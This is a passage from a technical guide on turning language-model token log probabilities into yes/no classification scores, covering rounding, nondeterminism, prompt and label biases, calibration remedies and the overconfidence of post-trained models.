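In the thread about truncated probabilities, a user compares log probabilities from an old OpenAI model and a newer one for what appears to be the same question. GPT-3.5 returned −0.02765364 for "good" and −4.532695 for "neutral". GPT-4.1 returned these values:

| Token | Log probability |
|---|---|
| "good" | −0.0000011 |
| "bad" | −13.7500010 |
| "good" with a leading space | −17.5000019 |
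| "neutral" | −19.7500019 |

Apart from rounding errors in the last digits, the gaps between "good" and the other tokens are 13.75, 17.5 and 19.75, all multiples of 0.125, as in OpenAI's guide. The yes/no thread has the same pattern. When asked whether a cashew apple is a berry, GPT-4o gave "yes" 32.08% and "no" 67.92%, which is log-odds of −0.75. GPT-4.1 gave them 9.53% and 90.47%, which is log-odds of −2.25.

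The steps are sometimes smaller. The same thread includes a gap of 19.734375 between two tokens, which is not a multiple of 0.125. This fits with the software storing logits in bfloat16, which has finer steps for numbers closer to zero. A very unlikely token can have a logit near zero, but when "Yes" and "No" are both plausible, their logits are large and the steps are coarse.

With steps of 0.125, log-odds between −5 and 5 can take only 81 values, which correspond to scores from 0.007 to 0.993. If the shop scores 10,000 messages, many will be tied, and reporting the scores to more decimal places won't separate them.

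Rounding a probability causes a separate, avoidable loss of information. With "good" as yes and "bad" as no, GPT-4.1's log-odds are 13.75 and the yes-score is 0.9999989. A spreadsheet with four decimal places would show 1.0000, and calculating the log-odds from that number would mean dividing by 1 − 1 = 0. Another case with log-odds of 17.5 would also show 1.0000, although its odds are about 42 times as high.

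Rounding distorts the log-odds well before the score reaches 1. A score of 0.9994 has log-odds of 7.42, but rounding it to 0.999 lowers them to 6.91. Near 0.5, rounding to three decimal places changes the log-odds by at most 0.002. At four decimal places, every score with log-odds above about 9.9 rounds to 1.0000.

The shop should therefore calculate log-odds by subtracting one log probability from the other, never from a rounded score. Even an unrounded score becomes exactly 1 once the log-odds exceed about 17.3 in the 32-bit format that many machine-learning programs use, or about 37 in the more precise 64-bit format. Matta and colleagues found that nearly all True/False scores in their main experiment were close to 0 or 1, so these limits matter in practice.

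A very large difference between the two log probabilities can cause the opposite problem, an exponential too big for the computer to store. *Positions Are Not Facts* avoids this by limiting the difference to between −80 and 80 before applying the exponential.

The answer mass can also come out slightly above 1, because the API may round the top token's log probability to 0 (a probability of 100%) and then list 19 more tokens with small probabilities. An excess of a few millionths is harmless, but an answer mass of 1.2 means that the program has counted a token twice.

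### Different scores for identical requests

Kensho's researchers found that identical requests can return different log probabilities, so the shop may get two slightly different scores for the same kettle message. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks and found that the log probability of each possible next token fluctuated around its average.

The cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process requests in batches whose size varies with load, and batch size affects the order of the calculations, so the shop's score depends slightly on how many other people are using the service. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a paper from the AI company Thinking Machines, which concludes that these changes in batch size are the main reason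 identical requests give different results.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this variation by running the same prompts 50 times alongside different sets of other prompts, using open-weight models on several types of graphics card. They calculated the standard deviation and range of each token's probability. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, while roughly 1% varied by 5 points. The variation was similar for all models and cards, and larger batches increased it.

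The probabilities varied little near 0 or 1 and much more between 0.2 and 0.8, but the logits varied by about the same amount everywhere. The softmax causes this difference because a small change d in the log-odds changes the yes-score s by about s × (1 − s) × d, which is largest when s is 0.5. The table shows how s changes when the log-odds rise by one step of 0.125.

| Yes-score before | Yes-score after | Change in percentage points |
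|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.531 | 3.1 |
| 0.939 | 0.946 | 0.7 |
| 0.9990 | 0.9991 | 0.01 |

A model that gives only extreme scores will therefore look very consistent. This consistency is not evidence that its scores are right, since even large changes in its log-odds would barely change them. So the shop should measure variation in the log-odds as well as in the scores.

To do this, it could choose 50 messages, including plenty with scores near its threshold, and send each one 10 times at different hours and on different days. Ten requests in the same minute would probably miss the effect of server load. For each message, it would then calculate the standard deviation and range of the log-odds and check whether the decision ever changed. According to a formula given by Fu and colleagues, the margin of error of the standard deviation is about 24% with 10 runs and about 10% with 50.

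If too many decisions change, the shop can send each borderline message several times and average the log-odds. Averaging four requests halves the noise if the variations are independent. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also keep the batch size fixed or use a more precise number format.

Results for a whole dataset are much more stable than individual scores. MoVa ran the same test five times with GPT-4o mini, and the AUC never changed by more than 0.01. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen yes case scores higher than a randomly chosen no case.

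Running a model on a different machine can also change the scores. Ansari ran some of the same models on an Nvidia card and on a Mac. The most probable number was the same on both machines in 96.2% of 3,715 comparisons, and typically less than 2% of the probability moved from one number to another.

Unlike random variation, a lasting change happens when a provider updates the model or its software. Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap test for such changes. They send the same short prompt several times in each of two periods, average each token's log probability within each period, and calculate how far apart the averages are. They then repeatedly split all the replies at random into two groups. If the random groups' averages are almost never as far apart as those of the two periods, the model has probably changed.

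Hourly checks of 189 services from 10 providers over more than four months found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models that companies were running for customers, and none affected the 19 OpenAI services. The count includes only large, sudden shifts, so it may miss smaller ones. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so the shop could easily afford it.

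### Tests to run before using the scores

A sample of about 200 varied messages is enough for most of these tests.

1. **Position.** Print the full list of alternatives for 20 replies. Yes and no tokens should be at or near the top of each list. If they all have tiny probabilities, the program is probably reading the wrong position.
2. **Spellings.** Look for any version of yes or no that the program doesn't count, including words in other languages if customers use them.
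3. **Direction.** Score ten obvious complaints and ten obvious thank-you notes. If the thank-you notes score higher, the program has swapped the labels. If both groups score high, it may be storing the model's confidence in its chosen answer.
4. **Agreement with the written answer.** At a temperature of 0, the model should write "Yes" when the score is above 0.5. Exceptions should occur only when the score is close to 0.5 or several spellings share the probability.
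5. **Agreement with sampling.** Choose a few messages with middling scores and request 200 replies to each at a temperature of 1. A score of 0.70 should produce about 140 yes answers, and usually between 127 and 153. Ansari did a larger version of this test with 5,000 replies from one model. The calculated probability of a valid answer was 0.150, and the model gave one 14.4% of the time.
6. **Answer mass.** Count the messages below 0.90 and read the model's full replies to them.
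7. **Missing values.** Count the empty lists, the −9999 placeholders and the cases where yes or no is missing. Make sure that the program doesn't turn any of them into a score of 0 or 1.
8. **Rounding.** Count how many scores are exactly 0 or 1 and how many different log-odds there are. If the log-odds are infinite, the program is calculating them from rounded scores or treating a missing answer as zero.
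9. **Repeated requests.** Measure the variation in the log-odds and count how many decisions change.
10. **Records.** Check that the program saves the prompt and the date along with the raw log probabilities and the exact model version.

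## How wording, labels and answer format change the score

Repeating an identical request usually changes a yes-score only slightly, but a different prompt can change it far more, even when the question means the same thing. Suppose the shop receives the message "The kettle came today, a week later than you promised." The model might give a yes-score of 0.80 for "Is this message a complaint?" and 0.45 for "Is the customer complaining?" With a threshold of 0.5, the two questions lead to opposite decisions.

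Two versions of a prompt commonly give scores that differ by 0.3. In the image-safety tests by Weng and colleagues, which used seven models, two datasets and 15 versions of the prompt, the standard deviation of an input's 15 scores averaged between 0.16 and 0.30.

### A preference for one label

A model can favour one label regardless of the input. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed OpenAI's GPT-3 a negative and a positive film review with their labels, then asked it to label a third text, "N/A". That text expresses no opinion, so the two labels should have been equally probable, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Part of the reason is that models favour words common in their training data. In a test with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

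Newer models have such preferences too. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs of questions, each a question and its negation, so exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. Judging by its first-token scores, the model answered no to both questions in 196 pairs and yes to both in only four. The two scores for yes added up to 0.74 on average instead of 1. The size of this shortfall depended on the form of the question, so a correction measured on one prompt may not suit another.

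The simplest kind of preference adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of every case. This leaves the ranking unchanged but moves borderline messages across the threshold. For example, adding 0.9 raises a score of 0.40 to 0.62.

### The order of the options

Many prompts offer lettered options, such as "A. True" and "B. False". In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) measured how much swapping the options changes a model's probabilities. The paper is about judging classifiers whose probabilities are hidden, but this test used open-weight models, whose probabilities can be read. They asked whether a statement was true or false, then asked again with "A. False" and "B. True", and compared the probability of the same answer, whichever letter it had.

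| Model | Average change in probability after the swap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0 |

The swap changes both the letter and the position of "True", so the test cannot separate a bias toward the letter A from a bias toward the first option. The low figure for Qwen may also understate the effect. Plaud and colleagues report that Qwen's probabilities were strongly concentrated near 0 and 1, where even a large change in the log-odds barely changes the probability. All four models date from 2024, so the test would need to be repeated for newer ones.

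If the prompt contains worked examples, their order also matters. Zhao and colleagues gave a small version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and changed only their order. Its accuracy on new reviews ranged from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%. The model tended to repeat the last example's label. In one case, three of the four examples were positive but the last was negative, and the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

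The number of examples in the prompt also affects how reliable the scores are. Zhang and colleagues tested Meta's LLaMA-30B on film reviews and found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.083 with no examples, 0.163 with one and 0.080 with eight. The first example nearly doubled the gap, even though it raised accuracy from 61% to 93%.

### The wording of the question

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether language models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. He asked five models, including GPT-4o, questions about legal texts, using five wordings. The table shows GPT-4o's written answers to the 3,394 English questions and illustrates the wordings with a question about whether a contract clause is valid.

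| Wording | Answer that means "valid" | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of clause is this? "Valid" or "Void" | Valid | 63% |
| Is this clause valid? | Yes | 37% |
| Do you agree that this clause is valid? | Yes | 42% |
| Don't you agree that this clause is valid? | Yes | 47% |
| Do you disagree that this clause is valid? | No | 43% |

Rewording the neutral question as a yes/no question reduced the share of "valid" answers from 63% to 37%. The share fell for all five models in English, but there was no clear pattern in German or Polish. "Don't you agree" produced more yes answers than "Do you agree" in all five models, which suggests that leading questions affect models too.

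Braun concludes that models prefer the word "no" regardless of its meaning, but the counts support this only weakly. A model with no preference for either word would answer "no" 3,394 times across the questions "Do you agree" and "Do you disagree", once for each text. GPT-4o did so 3,453 times, only slightly more, and the other four models did so between 2,374 and 2,712 times, so they leaned towards "yes". A more likely explanation is that the neutral question always named the same option first, and the models favoured it.

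Wording affects the score even when the prompt doesn't lead the model. Weng and colleagues used prompts such as "Return only the label, and it must be the first token" and others that allowed a short explanation after the label. Paraphrases with the same output rule accounted for 87% of the variation in scores, and differences between the output rules accounted for the other 13%.

### A first token that disagrees with the written answer

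A yes-score comes from the first word of the answer, but the full reply may give a different answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, comparing the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option chosen in the full reply, which a trained classifier identified. On exam questions, the two differed in 51.4% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, 13.2% for the largest, and 9% to 15% for three models from Mistral. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on its first tokens.

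Refusals and introductions such as "Sure" caused many of the mismatches. An example in the prompt that ended with "Answer: C" also caused the largest Llama 2's first token to indicate C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

*Look at the Text* (2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, also found that written answers changed less than first-token answers when the questions were altered. The exception was a Mistral model whose written and first-token answers usually matched.

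*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) reports the problem in newer models and distinguishes two forms of it. In the first, the most probable token is not an option, which a low answer mass reveals. In the second, the token looks like an option but is part of an ordinary phrase, such as the "A" in "A possible answer could be C". In the shop's case, a reply might begin "No doubt this is a complaint". The answer mass would be high and the score close to 0, although the reply means yes.

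Like Ansari, they write the start of the reply for the model, in this case "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". On one large exam benchmark, this raised the share of questions where the most probable token was a valid option from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 10.7% to 41.2% for Microsoft's Phi-4. Average accuracy over 14 benchmarks rose by 1.8 to 25.9 points, depending on the model. Adding an instruction to answer only with an option had less consistent effects. Writing the start of the reply needs no extra calls, but it requires an open-weight model or an API that accepts a partly written reply.

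Mismatches are much rarer with short yes/no questions. Braun told the models to answer with one word, and 99.4% of about 153,000 replies contained only yes or no.

### Remedies and their cost

The remedies for the other three causes are extra requests or a correction to the log-odds. The table shows what each remedy requires if the shop has 10,000 messages.

| Remedy | Calls | Errors that remain |
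|---|---|---|
| Swap the labels and average | 20,000 | Effects of the question's wording |
| Ask the negated question | 20,000 | Effects that differ between the two questions |
| Average over three paraphrases | 30,000 | Preferences that all three share |
| Subtract the log-odds of an empty input | 10,003 | Preferences that vary between messages |
| Subtract the average log-odds of the batch | 10,000 | The same, plus a shift if one class is rare |

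None of these helps if the model misunderstands what the shop counts as a complaint. Correcting that takes messages that people have labelled.

### Swapping the labels

For the message about the late kettle, the shop would proceed as follows.

1. Ask with "A. Complaint" and "B. Not a complaint". The model gives A 0.90 and B 0.10, so the log-odds of a complaint are ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20.
2. Ask again with "A. Not a complaint" and "B. Complaint". The model gives A 0.40 and B 0.60, so the log-odds of a complaint are ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41.
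3. Average the log-odds: (2.20 + 0.41) / 2 = 1.30.
4. Convert the result to a score: 1 / (1 + exp(−1.30)) = 0.79.

This works because the model's bias toward A cancels out. Let m be the log-odds based on the message alone and b the bias. The first request gives m + b and the second gives m − b, so their average is m. Half their difference is b, here 0.90, so the bias multiplies the odds of A by about 2.5. Averaging the two probabilities would have given 0.75 instead, because the same b changes a probability by different amounts depending on its starting value.

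The cancellation is exact only if b is the same in both requests. If the two versions give very different scores, averaging them hides the contradiction, so the shop should keep both scores and perhaps send the message to a clerk.

Reversing "Reply Yes or No" to "Reply No or Yes" cancels any preference for the first option, but not any preference for the word "Yes" itself, because "Yes" means yes in both versions.

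Two other versions need fewer calls. Plaud and colleagues chose the lettering at random for each question, which takes one call per case. The preference then averages out over the dataset, but each score is still too high or too low. The shop could instead run both letterings on 200 messages and calculate b for each message. If b hardly varies, the shop can keep one lettering and subtract the average b from the log-odds of all later messages.

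### Asking the negated question

The shop can ask whether a message is a complaint, then ask in a separate request whether it is not one. The two yes-scores should add up to about 1. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) calls this property complement consistency and notes that the rules of probability do not require a model to have it, because each request creates its own context.

In *Beyond Calibration*, the two scores in each pair should sum to 1. Qwen3.8-27B's sums were off by 0.293 on average, and 66.5% of them were off by more than 0.1. The sums from Jev, a decision model, were off by 0.064 on average, and 19.0% were off by more than 0.1.

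*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) recommends the symmetrical pair "Is it true that…?" and "Is it false that…?", because the negated question "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like an invitation to say yes.

To combine the answers, the shop subtracts the log-odds of the negated question from those of the original and halves the result. Suppose a message scores 0.30 as a complaint and 0.20 as not a complaint. Both answers are no, and the scores sum to only 0.50. The log-odds are −0.85 and −1.39, so the combined log-odds are (−0.85 + 1.39) / 2 = 0.27, which gives a score of 0.57 and changes the decision from no to a weak yes. This is right if the model is biased towards "No" equally strongly in both questions, but two requests aren't enough to tell whether it is. When the sum is this far from 1, a person should read the message.

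The scores for a statement and its negation can sum to 1 without being right. They would sum to 1 for a model that gave 0.5 to every question, and for one that gave 0.99 to a false statement and 0.01 to its negation.

### Averaging over paraphrases

When no wording is clearly best, the shop can write several and average their scores. Weng and colleagues evaluated this approach with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The average of 15 prompts had a lower log loss than the best single prompt in 13 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, even though they used the correct answers to choose that best prompt.

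Most of the benefit comes from the first few prompts. A typical set of three gave 60% of the improvement gained by going from one prompt to 15, and sets of five and seven gave 76% and 83%.

For paraphrases, the shop should average the scores and not the log-odds. Weng and colleagues compared 13 ways of combining prompts, and the plain average of the probabilities had the lowest log loss in 12 of 14 combinations. The average of the log-odds was best in one. A single extreme prompt can dominate an average of log-odds. If three prompts give scores of 0.9999, 0.40 and 0.40, the average score is 0.60, but averaging the log-odds and converting back to a score gives 0.94. For a label swap, the shop should average the log-odds, because the swap produces two shifts that are known to be opposite and cancel only on that scale. To use both methods, the shop can average the log-odds across the label swap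 within each paraphrase, convert each result to a score, then average the scores.

Averaging improves ranking less. In a typical combination, the averaged score had a higher AUC than only about half of the individual prompts. On the second dataset, the averaged score also had a higher log loss for five of the seven models than a constant score of 0.403, the share of unsafe images in the first dataset's training examples.

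The models made more mistakes on inputs whose scores varied a lot between prompts. But the average score's closeness to 0.5 was usually a better guide than this variation to which cases a person should check.

### Subtracting the log-odds of an empty input

Zhao and colleagues called their remedy contextual calibration. They put three meaningless inputs into the same prompt, one at a time: "N/A", a placeholder for a masked word, and an empty string. They averaged the model's preference across the three and corrected every real case for it. Each prompt needs these three calls only once, however many cases follow.

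They divided the probability of each label by its probability for the meaningless input. With two labels, this leads to the same decisions as subtracting the log-odds for the meaningless input from the log-odds for the real one. In the film example, "N/A" had a score of 0.618, or log-odds of 0.481. A review with a score of 0.60 has log-odds of 0.405. Subtracting 0.481 leaves −0.076, a score of 0.48, so the review changes from positive to negative. Across different tasks and prompts, the method raised the accuracy of GPT-3 and its predecessor GPT-2 by up to 30 percentage points.

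This correction works only if the empty input has no right answer. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a task where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When both the question and the sentence are replaced with "N/A", the two texts match, so a lean towards yes is reasonable, and correcting for it adds a bias instead of removing one.

The shop would have a similar problem, because an empty message is not a complaint. If the model gives an empty message a 0.02 probability of being a complaint, the log-odds are −3.89, and subtracting them adds 3.89 to the log-odds of every message. A thank-you note with a score of 0.05 would rise to 0.72. This doesn't happen with film reviews, because neither "Positive" nor "Negative" is the right label for an empty text, but "No" is often the right answer to a yes/no question about an empty text.

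Zhou and colleagues estimate the preference from real cases instead. They average each label's log probability over a batch of unlabelled inputs and subtract that average from the label's log probability on each input. For a yes/no question, this means subtracting the batch's average log-odds. On 13 classification tasks with Google's PaLM 2 models, this method had the best average accuracy of those they compared. But the average log-odds also depend on how common each class is. If only 5% of the shop's messages are complaints, the average should be well below zero, and subtracting it would push many ordinary messages over the threshold.

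Weng and colleagues tried the batch method on one of their prompts. It reduced log loss in 9 of 14 combinations but brought the scores closer to the observed frequencies in only 5. Averaging 15 prompts gave a lower log loss in all 14 but took 15 times as many calls.

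## How overconfident GPT and other instruction-tuned models are

Even a carefully worded prompt rarely produces calibrated scores. Instruction-tuned models, which were further trained to follow instructions, usually give their chosen answer a higher probability than their accuracy justifies. If the shop had people check every message that its model scored at about 0.99, they might find that only 85% were complaints. The gap depends on the model and on how hard the questions are.

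Most studies measure the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy with the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the model's answers by confidence into groups, often ten. They take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, then average these differences, giving larger groups more weight. If a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.95 each time and gets 80 right, the error is 0.15. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0. Underconfidence raises the error as much as overconfidence does, so the error alone doesn't show which one a model has.

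### Tests from 2022 to 2024

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. In one test, very close to yes/no classification, they took multiple-choice questions from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, and paired each question with its correct answer and, separately, with a randomly chosen wrong one. They then asked the model whether the proposed answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". The largest model's probabilities matched the observed frequencies well, except near 0 and 1, where even this base model was overconfident.

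Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on versions of these models that Anthropic had trained further with rewards for helpful and harmless replies. These versions looked very poorly calibrated, but dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 before the softmax largely fixed the problem, and the same value worked on three different sets of questions. For a yes/no question, this means dividing the log-odds by 2.5, which lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.86 and 0.93 to 0.74. Since one number was enough, the reward training seems to have stretched the log-odds by a fairly constant factor, leaving most of the information in them intact. They warned that more intensive training might distort scores in ways that a temperature can't fix, so 2.5 may not suit a current model.

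OpenAI reported a similar change in its own model a year later. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how GPT-4 was tested on part of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects with four options each, before and after post-training. The calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so GPT-4 had not become worse at answering.

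GPT-4's error of 0.074 implies that it was overconfident in its chosen answers by roughly 15 percentage points, because OpenAI counted the probabilities of all four options. If a model's confidence in its chosen answer is 0.15 too high on average, its probabilities for the other three options are too low by a total of 0.15, and averaging the combined error of 0.30 over four options gives 0.075. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of MMLU correctly, so it probably gave most of its choices a probability close to 100%.

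Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, compared 14 chat models, from the small Falcon 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Most were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate models were not noticeably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

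The probabilities were still useful, because wrong answers tended to have lower ones. The AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.757 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.518, barely better than chance, for Falcon 7B. Unlike calibration, this ability was strongly correlated with accuracy (0.83). It also varied between sets of questions and was weakest on WinoGrande, where the task is to work out who an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

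Plaut and colleagues then used only 20 labelled questions to choose a confidence threshold, and let the models decline to answer when their confidence was below it. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and declining scored zero. Per 100 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. A model's confidence score can therefore help the shop decide which messages a clerk should read, even if the model is overconfident.

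### Base models and their post-trained versions

OpenAI does not normally offer the base versions of its GPT models, so outside researchers use open-weight models to study what post-training does. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU. Earlier studies had always changed the training and the chat template together, so they could not show which one caused the overconfidence. To separate the two, the researchers tested each post-trained model once with its chat template and once with the plain text they gave the base model. The table shows the calibration error in each case.

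| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template | Share of wrong answers, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

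On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but increased the calibration error by 0.131. The chat template added another 0.027, about a sixth of the total increase. Leaving the template out would improve calibration only slightly and would lower accuracy by about one percentage point.

The last column helps put the errors in proportion. A model that gave every chosen answer a probability of 100% would have a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers. The two Gemma models are almost exactly there, so their confidence says next to nothing about which answers are right. The errors of the Llama models are only about half as large as this. (The paper describes the error as covering all four options, but values as large as Gemma's are possible only for the chosen answer. They are therefore not directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.074.)

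Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, repeated OpenAI's test on a wider range of open-weight models, up to 20 from five companies. They asked each model for a single letter and read the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Many of the post-trained models put nearly all the probability on one letter, whatever the question, while their base versions spread it more evenly. Mistral's models were an exception.

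Models that reason before answering fell into two groups. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and the token for that option then had almost all the probability. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options, and their final probabilities stayed more spread out. These two were calibrated about as well as the base models or better, though their reasoning was much longer. Qwen3 was badly calibrated in the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, possibly because they read its answer without letting it reason first. Müller and colleagues suspect that the companies' training methods explain the two groups, but they had no access to the training details.

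A low calibration error can be misleading when nearly all the scores are the same. On easy questions, it may mean only that the model rarely makes mistakes.

### Answers in the model's own turn

People often ask a model to check an answer it has just given. In the shop's case, the model might label a message "Complaint", and the shop might then ask in the same conversation whether that label is correct. The score for the second question is likely to be too high.

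Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six models whether each of the four options for each MMLU question was correct, one at a time. In one version, the option appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and in the other, in the user's turn. They measured the probability each model gave to "true". On average, it was 15.8 percentage points higher when the option was in the assistant's turn. The difference ranged from 7.0 points for Qwen3 30B to 31.2 for Gemma 3 4B.

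Two other ways of measuring confidence gave larger average differences. Asking for a percentage gave 18.1 points, and asking for a phrase such as "somewhat high" gave 26.8. Some of that may come from the wording, because the prompts for these two methods also changed "your answer" to "the answer".

One would expect the opposite from a model that simply agrees with its user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had good reason to give. Kadavath and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a language model usually has no way to tell its own words from someone else's, but the markers in a chat template provide one.

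The effect also appeared on questions without answer options. The probability of "true" was 19.5 points higher in the assistant's turn for maths word problems and 7.5 points higher for open-ended versions of the MMLU questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also had a difference of 7.6 points on MMLU.

Moving the answer to the user's turn requires no extra resources, and it reduced the six open-weight models' average calibration error on the true/false question from 0.288 to 0.190. The base models averaged 0.096, so the change removed about half of the error that post-training had added. The shop should therefore start a new conversation for the second question and put both the customer's message and the proposed label in the user's turn. Anyone who has a model grade its own earlier output can do the same.

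The models were overconfident even in the user's turn. Only one of the four options is correct, so the four confidences for a question should add up to 100%. The average total was between 135% and 243% in the user's turn and between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. For a yes/no classifier, this kind of overconfidence means too many high yes-scores, rather than scores that are too extreme in both directions. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature would not fix this, because it never moves a score across 0.5.

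### Hard and easy questions

A model's overconfidence on one set of questions does not reliably predict its overconfidence on another. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found the hard-easy effect, which psychologists also see in people. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and somewhat underconfident on the easiest. Across all questions, their confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%.

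These figures come from confidences the models wrote in their replies, such as 0.85, not from token probabilities. The table shows results for two OpenAI models, the chat model GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, whose token probabilities are not available.

| Questions | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | o3: accuracy | o3: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 36% | 86% | 97% | 82% |
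| True/false trivia | 85% | 93% | 86% | 83% |
| Reading comprehension from the SAT, a US college admission test | 93% | 79% | 98% | 76% |
| Science questions | 97% | 92% | 98% | 83% |

GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 36% to 97%, but its average confidence ranged only from 79% to 93%. The logic puzzles were hard for GPT-4o and easy for o3, but the two models were similarly confident, so GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points and o3 was underconfident by 15. The comparison used only 86 puzzles, but a 50-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

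Since puzzles and trivia differ in more than difficulty, Michael and colleagues also wrote a test in which only the difficulty changes. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. The models' average confidence that a guess was within one year of the truth was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

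The overconfidence on hard questions probably applies to token probabilities too. Müller and colleagues read token probabilities and found higher calibration errors on multi-step maths and expert science questions than on questions that mostly test recall. A model whose scores are nearly always close to 1 would be expected to show this pattern, because those scores are almost right when the model is correct 97% of the time and far too high when it is correct 36% of the time.

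The underconfidence on easy questions is less likely to carry over to token probabilities. Michael and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidences for GPT-4o and two Llama models. However, they had asked the models to reason first, which by itself raises the probability of the final answer.

If the shop tested the model only on obvious complaints and thank-you notes, the scores would therefore look better than they are. The ambiguous messages, such as a polite question about a late parcel, are the ones that need a reliable score, and the model is probably most overconfident on them.

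### GPT models on questions with known odds

For ordinary questions, researchers can only check calibration across a group. For games of chance, they can check a single question, because the correct probability is known. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) tested models on sentences about someone drawing a marble from a bag, and compared the probabilities they gave each colour with the numbers of marbles. With 98 blue and 99 red marbles, the probability of red should be about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

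The table compares four GPT models with some simple rules by how far each was from the correct probabilities over 165,000 such problems. A perfect score is 0.

| Model or rule | Average distance from the correct probabilities |
|---|---|
| Always give the more common colour 70% | 0.15 |
| Choose the probabilities at random | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.42 |
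| Always give the more common colour 100% | 0.47 |

All four did worse than random numbers, mainly because they put too much probability on one colour. The eight open-weight models in the study had the same fault. Their base versions spread the probability much more evenly, though they often gave most of it to words that were neither colour.

Someone who reads a yes-score as a probability needs the model to give a near tie a score close to 0.5, and GPT-4o did not do that here. The 99.7% does not necessarily mean that the model misjudged the odds, since a writer who has to finish the sentence with one colour may sensibly choose the more common one every time. But the researchers had told the post-trained models to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text.

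Kensho, the company where Lovering works, later ran 10,000 new marble problems on each of several newer models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. None of them came closer to the correct probabilities than GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 always gave the more common colour the higher probability, an improvement over GPT-4.1 mini, which almost always chose whichever colour came first. But its probabilities still clustered near 0 and 1, so they did not reflect how much more common that colour was.

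### Middling scores from GPT models

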